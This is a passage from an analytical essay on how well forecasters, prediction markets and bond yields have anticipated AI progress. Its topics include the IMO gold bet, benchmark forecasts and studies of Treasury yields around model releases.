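For the three benchmarks, the figures are presumably the chances forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. If forecasters are well calibrated, only about one result in ten should be so high that they gave it a 10% chance or less. Three of these four results were that high by the superforecasters' estimates. If the four were independent, Fisher's method, a standard way of combining them, implies that calibrated forecasters would do this badly less than 1% of the time. For the domain experts, the figure is about 13%, so their performance could easily be bad luck.

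But better language models raised all of the results, so they were not independent, and the four surprises may amount to only one or two. The 1% therefore makes the evidence against the superforecasters look stronger than it is.

Overlooking Minerva does not fully explain why the forecasters underestimated progress on MATH. In the first round, many had not taken the model into account, and they gave only a 5% chance that MATH scores would exceed 55% by 2024. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament, after seeing the jump in scores, but the new forecasts were still too low.

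Forecasters in the same tournament overestimated progress in hydrogen production and carbon removal, so they do not underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Adjusting every forecast toward faster progress would have made these less accurate.

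On the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend formula. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. As with the twenty breaks priced at 5%, a good score on such questions is weak evidence of foresight.

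Accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so the short-term record doesn't show whose long-term forecasts to trust. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%.

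### Four years of forecasts of olympiad gold

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI researchers who disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance, looked for a question on which their predictions differed. They chose whether an AI would earn gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the 2025 contest. The teenagers who compete have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems with full proofs, each worth seven points. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, recorded his own estimate as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%.

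Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought gold unlikely, so the result can be only weak evidence of who forecasts better. If each had started with $1,000 and bet against the other by the Kelly rule, a contract paying $1 on gold would have been priced at 12 cents, the average of their beliefs. Yudkowsky would have ended with $1,333 and Christiano with $667 if gold came, or $955 and $1,045 if it didn't. Christiano proposed the same exchange in terms of credibility. Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own would double if gold came and fall slightly if it didn't. He later added that neither of them had thought carefully enough for observers to change their views that much.

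A reader of Christiano's post created a play-money market on Manifold, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. It would resolve Yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. The table lists the market's price alongside the other forecasts.

| When | Forecaster | Instrument | Chance of gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Christiano | Individual forecast | 8% |
| November 2021 | Yudkowsky | Individual forecast | At least 16% |
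| Early 2022 | Manifold | Play-money market | 58%, then 40% |
| June to October 2022 | Superforecasters | Crowd forecast | 2.3% |
| June to October 2022 | Domain experts | Crowd forecast | 8.6% |
| Late July 2024 | Manifold | Play-money market | 69% |
| About February 2025 | Manifold | Play-money market | 82% |
| Just before the announcement in July 2025 | Manifold | Play-money market | About 40% |
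| Just after it | Manifold | Play-money market | 93% |

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points, exactly the threshold for gold. Google DeepMind reported the same score two days later. According to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025), the olympiad's president confirmed Google's result, while OpenAI had arranged its own grading. Christiano conceded, and the market resolved Yes.

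Manifold's price in 2022 looks far more accurate than the tournament's forecasts, but that may be partly because sceptics didn't want to lock up their money for years. The trader who moved the price from 58% to 40% complained about this, despite thinking the bet was excellent. If it kept other sceptics from selling, the price stayed higher than it otherwise would have, and so closer to the truth.

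The price in 2024 and early 2025 is better evidence. In July 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its systems had scored 28 points, a silver-medal standard, although they had taken longer than the contest allows. Traders could see how close that was to gold and that one more contest remained.

The fall from 82% to about 40% is harder to explain. A second play-money market, Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, covered only the 2025 contest and fell similarly, from 69% at a trading volume of 110,000 units of the site's currency to 43% at 290,000. One likely cause is that the leading public models did badly on proofs that spring. A trader on Manifold pointed out that they had scored under 5% on the US national olympiad, whose problems are similar, though another replied that a newer model, Gemini 2.5, had scored about 25%. Commenters on *OpenAI claims IMO gold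 medal* (2025) noted that the price also drifted down as the year went on without a success.

If that is right, traders based their forecasts on the models they could test, while the models that won gold were still private. The price moved away from the outcome in the months when prices on most contracts move toward it, so the market did not give early warning. This is only one contract, though, and a 40% chance was not a large error.

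The people who could have supplied the missing information hadn't had it for long either. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's effort, had been one of Steinhardt's students, and in 2021 he forecast a score of only 30% on MATH by July 2025. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, he recalls that in his first week at OpenAI he thought gold in 2025 was "really unlikely", a more sceptical view than Manifold's forecast.

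### Contracts that did not pay for gold

People who bet real money on the same achievement faced different rules. The rules of Polymarket's 2025 contract first set the condition for Yes as "any AI" winning gold by the end of the year. They then named two prize bodies as the resolution source, the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad, with Yes winning if either showed that an AI had won its challenge or prize. Struct, a website that displays Polymarket's trading records, lists 929 traders and about $1 million in volume. Yes last traded at 0.1 cents.

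Traders were forecasting what the prize bodies would say. If that price were the probability that an AI had won gold, it would mean traders were almost certain none had, months after two laboratories had reported it. Yudkowsky noticed this difficulty in 2021 in the IMO Grand Challenge, which required developers to release the system as open source before the contest began. He called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and based his own forecast on technical capability instead. Both winning models were unreleased, so they could not have met that condition.

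Kalshi's contract, *AI wins IMO gold medal this year*, had a similar rule, under which the IMO Grand Challenge's committee and XTX Markets, the trading firm behind the other prize, would verify the outcome. Yes cost about 30 cents in spring 2025. Around that time, a trader on Manifold said that real-money markets were at 30% while Manifold was at 70%, and another suggested that the real-money contracts required an open-source AI.

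The wording could explain the whole difference. A trader who gave gold a 70% chance, and thought the named bodies had a 43% chance of recognising it, would have valued Yes at 30 cents (0.70 × 0.43). The lower price is therefore not evidence that people are more sceptical when they have money at stake, and the real-money traders don't deserve praise for ending up near zero.

Play-money markets could disagree for the same reason. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* resolved No after the same contest because no public model came close in an independent evaluation by MathArena. MathArena is a project that tests models on new competition problems. A professor then claimed a gold-medal result with a public model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by having it work in stages. The market's creator had said that he would admit a mistake only if the same method also worked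 on the 2026 problems, because a method designed after the contest might have drawn on the known solutions.

Polymarket listed the olympiad again for 2026 under the same rule. According to Struct, buyers paid between 70 and 82 cents for Yes over about nine days around early June 2026, even though the previous contract had become almost worthless. Either they expected the prize bodies to act this time or they hadn't read the rule closely. The price may reflect only a handful of people, since the contract had attracted just $6,000 in total and the largest recent trade was worth about $70.

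The price was apparently much lower after the July 2026 contest. An unofficial copy of Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* lists Yes at 15% in one place and 22% in another, and the contract was still open until 31 December. Two laboratories had already reached the gold-medal standard a year earlier, so any fall was probably due to doubt about the prize bodies rather than about AI.

### How much gold revealed about progress

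Christiano said in 2022 that olympiad gold would raise his probability of transformative AI (AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards or on human survival) by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. The research group Epoch AI has argued that this particular contest justified only a small update.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the American team. The models solved the five problems rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and failed the one rated 50. Only one earlier contest since 2000 had as many problems rated 25 or lower. Google had announced in May that its model had solved a problem rated 30, and its specialised system AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The 2025 contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so its results could not show whether the new models had matched or surpassed AlphaProof.

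Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) made this point before the contest. It warned that medals were an unreliable measure because the threshold depends on how human contestants score. It gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold and said that an AI might win gold by grinding through an unusually convenient set of problems.

He also gave a 5% chance that a general language model would either find a creative solution or solve the third or sixth problem, normally the two hardest. Both models solved the third, so the condition was literally met. But that problem was unusually easy that year, and he saw no sign of the creativity he had been looking for. A market contract with the same wording would have resolved Yes and made his forecast look badly wrong.

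The argument for taking gold more seriously is that the 2025 models were general language models that wrote ordinary proofs within the contest's time limit. The 2024 systems were specialised, and AlphaProof wrote its proofs in a formal language that a computer could check. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* treats this difference as the more important news. Epoch AI partly agrees, since each model had one attempt at each problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap, but it regards this as an advance in reliability rather than a new ability.

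I find Epoch's argument about the medal persuasive, and it also affects how to judge the forecasts. Both models scored exactly 35, so a slightly harder fourth or fifth problem could have meant silver. The tournament's 2.3% forecast would then have looked sensible, even though AI would have been just as capable. Forecasting the score or the hardest problem solved would be a better test than forecasting the medal.

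### The survey of 2025

Forecasters did much better in a survey that AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran around the end of 2024. The 421 respondents recorded their expectations for the end of 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience with AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), and the best scores on some benchmarks rose sharply. The table shows the results Epoch AI reported.

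| Benchmark | Best score before o3 | Best score after o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; experts score 1) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | No new score | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | No new score | 62% | 82% |

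The median forecast was closer than a no-change forecast on all five benchmarks, even when the no-change forecast uses the scores after o3. This was a better result than the tournament's. The largest error was 20 points, on Cybench. Some respondents expected laboratories to withhold high Cybench scores because these would suggest that a model could carry out cyberattacks, so they were partly forecasting what companies would publish.

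Respondents were less accurate about effects outside the benchmarks. They underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, expecting $16 billion when the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included an out-of-date number for OpenAI, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. That explains only part of the error, because the growth implied by their forecast, 3.4 times, would have raised the correct starting figure to about $22 billion. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

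They also estimated whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models. They gave 60% to an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

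### Whether forecasters had already seen the jump

The survey's success would be less impressive if respondents were only following a jump that had already happened. o3 accounted for 22 of the year's 39 points of progress on FrontierMath and 17 of 26 on SWE-bench Verified, two of the three benchmarks on which the median forecasts were most accurate. On OSWorld and Cybench, where respondents had no new score to work from, they underestimated progress.

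RE-Bench doesn't fit this explanation. The best score had barely moved when respondents answered, and it then nearly doubled, almost exactly as they had predicted. They may have reasoned that a method that had worked well for mathematics and programming would soon work for AI research tasks too. That would be genuine but modest foresight, because the method was already known.

In Steinhardt's contests, too, the crowd missed Minerva's jump on MATH, and most forecasters then predicted the next year's score fairly well. In both cases the good forecasts came after a jump and looked about a year ahead. The tournament's superforecasters also had time to take Minerva into account, but their questions ran for two years or more, and they fell behind again as new kinds of model appeared. I suspect that seeing a jump improves forecasts until the next one.

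The survey respondents were unusually optimistic about AI, which could also explain their results, since optimism helps in a year of fast progress. However, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the benchmark results no better than those who expected such machines later, and if anything slightly worse.

A cleaner test would compare the answers given before o3 with those given afterwards. The organisers updated the starting scores only several weeks after opening the survey, and some respondents were still reasoning from a score of 55% on SWE-bench Verified. Respondents anticipated the jump in scores if the early answers were nearly as accurate as the late ones, and mostly reacted to it if the early answers were much lower.

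### Metaculus's record on AI questions

Metaculus has the longest public record of crowd forecasts about AI. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making organisation, examined 69 Metaculus questions that it had commissioned and that had resolved by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts were neither too high nor too low, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The crowd had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Its forecasts of economic measures were also slightly high, but the difference could be due to chance.

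The study's author doubts that the questions can support the reading that AI advances quickly on well-defined tests while its wider effects lag behind. The questions on computing power were mostly about supercomputers that run scientific simulations rather than AI, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends heavily on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also resolved before or soon after ChatGPT's release. The crowd also underestimated AI revenue in 2025, which doesn't fit the pattern.

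Metaculus forecasts on the AI questions were inaccurate. The site uses a logarithmic score, on which zero means doing no better than spreading probability evenly over all possible answers. The AI questions averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numeric questions on the site. About 30% of the AI forecasts scored below zero. The questions carried prize money, but it evidently wasn't enough to overcome their difficulty or a lack of careful forecasters.

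Earlier studies mostly agree. A 2021 study of 64 questions found weak, inconclusive signs of bias. Another, from March 2023, found that Metaculus had a worse Brier score on AI than on its other subjects. Metaculus replied with an analysis of all 152 AI questions that had resolved by then, which found that its forecasts were clearly better than chance but worse than its average.

In Open Philanthropy's sample, forecasts scored no worse on questions with a longer wait between closing and resolution. The sample mostly compared waits of under a year with waits of about two years, and each question was about something different, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the advantage of one-year forecasts elsewhere. Scores were also no better on questions with more forecasters, at least within the range of 25 to 100 people per question.

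The choice of forecasters may matter more. Metaculus put a smaller set of questions from late 2019 and early 2020 to a selected group of its best forecasters and AI safety experts. Their average score was 1.77, and their forecasts showed no bias. However, only 11 of the numerical questions had resolved, and these questions may have been easier.

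## What bond yields say about transformative AI

Metaculus forecasters stake no money, and hardly anyone trades event contracts that run for decades. Government bonds avoid both problems, because investors hold trillions of dollars' worth of them and the longest US bonds repay after 30 years. They also don't require an exchange to word a question or choose someone to judge the outcome. Transformative AI would change how much people value money they receive decades from now, so investors who expect it should pay a different price for a long-term bond. In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that such investors would pay much less, and that bond prices were far too high for investors to think transformative AI likely in the next few decades.

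The argument concerns the real interest rate, which is what a lender earns after inflation. The US government sells inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields measure real rates fairly directly. With ordinary bonds, Fama had to estimate expected inflation first.

### Why people who expect riches or extinction save less

Someone who expects to be much richer next year has little reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then than it does now, and someone who expects to be dead by then has no reason to save. In both cases people lend less and try to borrow more, which pushes interest rates up.

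Chow and colleagues give an extreme example in which there is a 50% chance of human extinction within a year and incomes otherwise stay the same. Anyone who borrows $10 at 0% will repay $5 on average, so everyone wants to borrow. Borrowing stops being attractive only when the rate reaches 100%, because borrowers then have a 50% chance of repaying $20, which averages $10.

The general formula comes from the same comparison. A lender gives up $1 of spending today and receives 1 + r dollars in a year. The bargain is exactly worth making when

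1 = (1 + r) × (1 − δ) × (1 + g)^−γ / (1 + ρ)

where 1 − δ is the chance of being alive to spend the money and (1 + g)^−γ is how much less an extra dollar will matter once consumption has grown by g. When all the rates are small, this simplifies to r = ρ + δ + γg. If growth is uncertain, there is one more term:

r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²σ²

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| r | Real interest rate | 3% |
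| ρ | Impatience: how much people prefer enjoyment now to the same enjoyment in a year | 1% |
| δ | Yearly risk of extinction | 0 |
| γ | Aversion to uneven consumption: the percentage by which an extra dollar loses value when consumption rises by 1% | 1 |
| g | Expected growth in consumption | 2% |
| σ | Uncertainty: the standard deviation of growth | close to 0 |

If aligned AI raised growth to 30% a year, the rate in this example would rise from 3% to 31%. Real rates in the data Chow and colleagues collected never went above 5%.

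The uncertainty term is negative because people save as insurance against bad years, when an extra dollar matters most. If γ is 2, an increase in expected growth from 2% to 4% raises the interest rate by four percentage points. But if AI also raised the standard deviation of growth from 2 to about 14 percentage points, extra saving would cancel nearly all of that increase.

For growth to raise interest rates, it must also make an extra dollar less useful. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) discusses a related case, in which AI leads to valuable new goods, such as a treatment that adds 20 healthy years to a life. A rich person may then want the next dollar as much as they did when they were poor, so they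 would keep saving and growth would not raise interest rates. The same is true if people care only about how much they consume relative to others. In both cases, a higher risk of extinction would still raise rates.

### From AI timelines to a 30-year yield

Chow and colleagues used forecasts by the researcher Ajeya Cotra to model how the prospect of transformative AI would affect bond yields. Cotra put the yearly chance of transformative AI at 2% until 2030, 3% until 2036 and 4% until 2052. Chow and colleagues assumed a 15% chance that the AI would cause extinction and an 85% chance that it would raise economic growth to 30% a year. Their model gives a 30-year real yield of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI is impossible.

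A rough calculation explains most of the difference. Cotra's yearly figures add up to a 63% chance of transformative AI by 2052. If it arrives well before the bond matures, the holder will be dead or so rich that the money hardly matters, since ten years of 30% growth would multiply consumption by nearly 14. The payment is therefore useful in only about 37% of cases, so investors should pay about 37% of what they otherwise would. Over 30 years, that discount adds 3.3 percentage points to the yearly yield.

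It also follows that the yield can't distinguish hope from fear. When Chow and colleagues raised the chance that AI would cause extinction from 0% to 100%, the yield rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. The date matters far more:

| Chance of transformative AI | Increase in the 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (the Cotra estimates) | about 3 points |
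| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

### The choice in 2023

The 30-year real yield in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022 and had averaged 0.7% over the year. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably a long way off or investors were badly wrong. If investors were wrong, someone could profit by betting against a fund of long-dated inflation-linked bonds, which would lose about 60% of its value if yields rose by three percentage points. Chow and colleagues estimated that at least $1 trillion was at stake in US government debt alone. They thought markets were usually efficient, so they took low yields as evidence for long timelines, though only as one consideration among several.

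Some of their evidence for market efficiency is weaker than it looks. They cite the lithium shares of 1954 and say that no public information connected the metal with the bomb, but the press had already reported the connection. They also show that high real rates have usually preceded fast growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. On that pattern, a yield of 1.6% on ten-year bonds implied growth of 2.6% a year over the following decade. No country in the sample came close to the 30% annual growth that transformative AI might bring, so the pattern may not hold in that case.

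With no chance of transformative AI, the model gives a yield of 2.8%, which is 1.2 percentage points above the actual yield. Chow and colleagues attribute the gap to factors they left out, such as precautionary saving. But the gap is slightly larger than the effect that a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 has on the model's yield. So although the low yield in 2022 was good evidence that investors did not expect transformative AI within five or ten years, it could not show whether they put the chance by 2043 at zero or 20%.

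### Yields since 2022

By the end of 2024 the 30-year real yield was roughly 2.5%, nearly a percentage point higher than two years before. According to the table, the chance of transformative AI by 2043 would have to rise from zero to a little under 20% to produce that increase.

The rise may have had nothing to do with AI, however. The same yield had already risen by two percentage points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attribute mostly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) tracks r*, the real short-term rate that investors expect in the long run, after temporary disturbances have passed. It rose by about one point from its low in 2020 or 2021 to 2025, but most of the increase came between 2021 and 2023, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of 2022. In March 2026,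 Halperin was still discussing why interest rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations (*Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Mercatus Center, 2026).

A bet against long-dated inflation-linked bonds at the end of 2022 would have gained about 18% over the next two years as yields rose, before the cost of holding the position. This is far less than 60%, and a bet on persistent inflation or government borrowing would have paid just as well.

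AI systems did much better on several benchmarks than forecasters had expected in 2022, but yields stayed far below the levels that short timelines imply. Investors may have correctly seen that benchmarks are a poor guide to the economy, or they may not have been paying attention, so the check doesn't show that they were right either. Nobody can score a forecast of no transformative AI by 2032 until that year has passed.

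### Whether anyone would make the trade

Critics reply that an investor who foresees transformative AI cannot get rich from it because, as with some event contracts, the money arrives when it is no longer useful. An asset that paid $100 the day after transformative AI arrived would be worthless to its last owner, so nobody would want to be the last owner. The owner before that would then have nobody to sell to, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier owner, so the asset would be worth nothing today.

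An investor can still profit from betting on rising yields if other people change their minds in time, but this is a bet on their beliefs. If informed investors don't make it, yields will rise noticeably only when tens of millions of ordinary savers decide to spend more. A low yield would then reflect the average saver's beliefs much more than those of the best-informed investors.

Chow and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that anyone who refuses the bet must believe both that AI will transform the world almost overnight and that investors won't notice beforehand. They also point out that an investor can gain even if nobody else ever changes their mind, by borrowing at today's low rates and spending the money now, for instance on AI safety research.

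The point about borrowing is a good answer to the claim that foresight is worthless, but it doesn't show that yields would move. Lenders want collateral, so even someone certain that the world will end in ten years can borrow only a limited amount. As in event markets, traders who are right still need enough money to move the price.

A more basic objection, from a commenter on the 2023 essay, was that a price can reflect only what traders have thought about, and probably almost none of them had ever estimated the chance of transformative AI. Others replied that with so much money at stake, somebody would have. They argued over whether the market had reacted late to COVID-19. US shares began to fall on 20 February 2020, two weeks after one commenter's household had started stocking up in case they couldn't leave home. But another commenter found that 21 February was the first day on which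 at least three countries outside China reported ten or more new cases, so investors may have been waiting for evidence that the virus was spreading. People who lived through the pandemic still disagree about whether the market was late, even though data arrived daily.

### Yields around model releases

The level of yields depends on too many things to reveal much about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) instead examines how yields changed when AI companies released new models. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. By Chow and colleagues' argument, good news about AI should raise yields. On average, yields fell after these releases, by more than ten basis points (0.10 percentage points) at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

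Andrews and Farboodi then used Metaculus to sort the releases into good and bad news. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 of the releases (good news) and later around the other 13 (bad news). Metaculus's poor record on AI questions matters less here because they used the forecast only to measure how opinion changed. Most of the fall in yields came around the 17 good-news releases, and yields did not rise around the other 13.

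Thirty dates is a small sample, and bond yields move for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi tested how easily chance could produce the same result. In a permutation test, they drew 5,000 random sets of trading days, each with as many days per year as there were real releases, and counted how often yields changed as much as they did around the real releases. This assumes that companies' release dates are as good as random within a year. A time-shift test avoids that assumption by keeping the actual pattern of release dates and shifting the yield data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. Because the shift requires yield data from after each release, the test leaves out releases after 7 July 2025.

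The table shows the p-values, each the chance of a result at least as extreme if releases and yields were unrelated. They account for Andrews and Farboodi's testing many maturities at once.

| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Permutation | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| All | Time shift | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| Metaculus date moved earlier | Permutation | 0.7% | 4.0% |
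| Metaculus date moved earlier | Time shift | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| Metaculus date moved later | Permutation | 97.6% | 74.4% |
| Metaculus date moved later | Time shift | 100% | 100% |

A significant result in one group but not the other doesn't prove that the groups differ, so a third test ranks the releases to check whether yields fell most where the Metaculus date moved earlier by the most. They did over the shorter window (p = 0.3%), but over the longer one the relationship could easily be chance (p = 44.1%). The evidence is therefore fairly strong for the weeks closest to a release and weak beyond that.

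Some other explanations seem unlikely. GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, but the result keeps the same direction when any one, two or three dates are dropped, although dropping certain pairs or triples makes it statistically insignificant. The falls in long-term yields around good-news releases also looked unusual when Andrews and Farboodi compared them with yield changes around randomly chosen Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or technology conferences.

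Oddly, though, neither Nvidia's share price nor the S&P 500 moved much more than usual around the same releases. If investors learned enough about AI to change the price of government debt, we might expect shares in the main supplier of AI chips to move too. Investors may have lowered their profit forecasts while lower interest rates made each dollar of future profit more valuable, so that the two effects cancelled out.

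The study has had a small test on new data. Its September 2025 version, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), covered releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that yields fell. Andrews and Farboodi later analysed 2025 separately and found that yields again fell around good-news releases, though the estimate was imprecise. It was not a clean test, because they had changed their statistical method in the meantime.

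### One fall in yields, two beliefs

A fall in r doesn't reveal which term in the formula changed. To find out, Andrews and Farboodi first checked for uncertainty. If people don't know whether AI will permanently raise growth by one point or by three, the difference to their income is small after a year but large after 20. More uncertainty of this kind should therefore lower distant interest rates more than near ones. In fact, real rates for periods between ten and 20 years ahead fell by about the same amount at every horizon, 0.098 percentage points per release. Uncertainty seems to have played little part, which leaves

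change in r = change in δ + γ × change in g = −0.098

Here δ covers any extreme outcome that makes a bond's payment worthless, whether extinction or an abundance so great that money no longer matters. If γ is 2, all the following changes in belief have exactly the same effect on the yield:

| Change in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome | Change in expected yearly growth | Change in r |
|---|---|---|
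| 0 | −0.049 points | −0.098 points |
| −0.098 points | 0 | −0.098 points |
| −0.040 points | −0.029 points | −0.098 points |
| −0.198 points | +0.050 points | −0.098 points |

In the top row, investors have become gloomier about AI's effect on the economy. In the second, they think a catastrophe or a utopia is less likely than before, and in the bottom row they have become more optimistic about growth. Even within the top row, the size of the fall in expected growth depends on the assumed value of γ, and would be twice as large if γ were 1.

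Both simple readings become hard to believe when the changes they imply are added up over 30 releases. The first implies that investors cut their forecasts of annual growth by 1.47 percentage points, which is most of rich countries' usual growth. The second implies that the yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by 2.93 percentage points, so it must have started at least that high. A risk of 2.93% a year comes to 59% over 30 years, and investors who believed that in 2022 would have wanted a real yield of nearly 6%, not 1.6%. Investors may have partly reversed their views between releases, but the model may also be wrong. Andrews and Farboodi regard its assumptions as implausible.

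Bond prices also give direct evidence that extreme outcomes can't be the whole explanation. Extinction would make an ordinary bond and an inflation-linked bond due on the same day equally worthless, so a change in extinction risk alone wouldn't change the ratio of their prices. But around the releases, long-term ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to inflation-linked ones, possibly because investors lowered their inflation forecasts.

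Readers can draw opposite conclusions from these results. Marginal Revolution answered "No" to the question in the 2025 version's title, which makes sense if falling yields mean lower expected growth or a smaller chance of extreme outcomes. In the 2026 version, Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors do take transformative AI seriously, because otherwise there would be no reason for a new chatbot to affect government bond prices.

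### Who gains from AI and who holds the bonds

The formula treats the economy as one person. If different people hold shares and bonds, good news about AI can lower yields. Suppose workers earn $70 of every $100 of income and company owners earn $30, and AI is expected to raise the owners' income to $60 and reduce the workers' to $60 over the next ten years. The economy would grow by 1.8% a year, while workers' income would shrink by 1.5% a year. With γ at 2, growth would add 3.6 percentage points to the interest rate if the average person set it, but workers' falling income would subtract 3.1 points if they were the ones buying bonds.

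Andrews and Farboodi cite a 2026 paper by Caleb Maresca in which AI enriches people who own risky assets, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may become poorer. The economist Ricardo Caballero instead emphasizes the savings of the rich. In his account, wealthy households save a larger share of what they have, so demand for safe assets rises if they receive most of the gains from AI.

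Inequality can also raise interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that people's wealth when transformative AI arrives will determine how much AI labour they control. In this model, households compete for wealth beforehand and interest rates rise substantially. In another of Maresca's models, the prospect of AI can lower rates.

In 2023, Chow and colleagues thought that inequality would weaken their argument only a little. They argued that prices depend most on the wealthiest investors, and that those who expected to become extremely rich would want to spend more right away. They also doubted that the whole economy could grow by 30% a year without nearly everyone benefiting. Their reply is reasonable for explosive growth, but less so for a more ordinary boom in which profits rise and wages don't.

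Daniel Björkegren's results also suggest that bond yields depend partly on who benefits from AI. Building on the earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, he separated closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields fell around closed releases but rose around open ones. If only news about the pace of AI mattered, yields should have moved in the same direction around both. Open models might spread the gains more widely, while closed ones might concentrate them in a few companies, which would fit the inequality accounts. This explanation is speculative because there were few important open releases. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 open releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their own sample, yields still fell around good-news releases, but the result was less significant.

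Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron propose that AI makes government debt safer. Faster growth would raise tax revenue and make the government more likely to repay, so investors would accept a lower yield. If so, the price of insurance against a US default should have fallen around the releases. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear pattern in the price of five-year insurance, although yields on five-year bonds fell. This is some evidence against the idea, but AI might take longer to affect public finances than the five years the insurance covers.

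### Data centres and the rise in long-run rates

Companies that build data centres have to raise money for them, which should push interest rates up. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) used this spending to infer what people expect from AI. The five largest US technology companies spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and were forecast to spend about twice that in 2026. They risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, the model implies high expected economic growth, with much uncertainty.

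Investment in data centres seems to contradict the reading of falling yields as a sign of lower expected growth, but the executives who approve data centres may disagree with the people who buy government bonds. Executives may also invest because they fear losing to a competitor, even if they doubt that the industry as a whole will earn a good return.

American central bankers also disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. According to Christensen and Rudebusch, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr expects AI to raise long-run rates by increasing investment and reducing household saving. The chair, Kevin Warsh, expects it to hold down inflation by expanding what the economy can produce, which would allow lower rates.

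Christensen and Rudebusch, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, tested whether AI news could explain the rise in r* since 2020. They took 26 AI release dates, most of them from Andrews and Farboodi's list, and added up the changes in r* from the day before each release to the day after. Over those days, r* fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points, depending on which of four models they used to estimate it, although it had risen by an average of 1.16 points since its low point. News about government borrowing accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and r* also fell around Federal Reserve meetings, so most of the increase remains unexplained.

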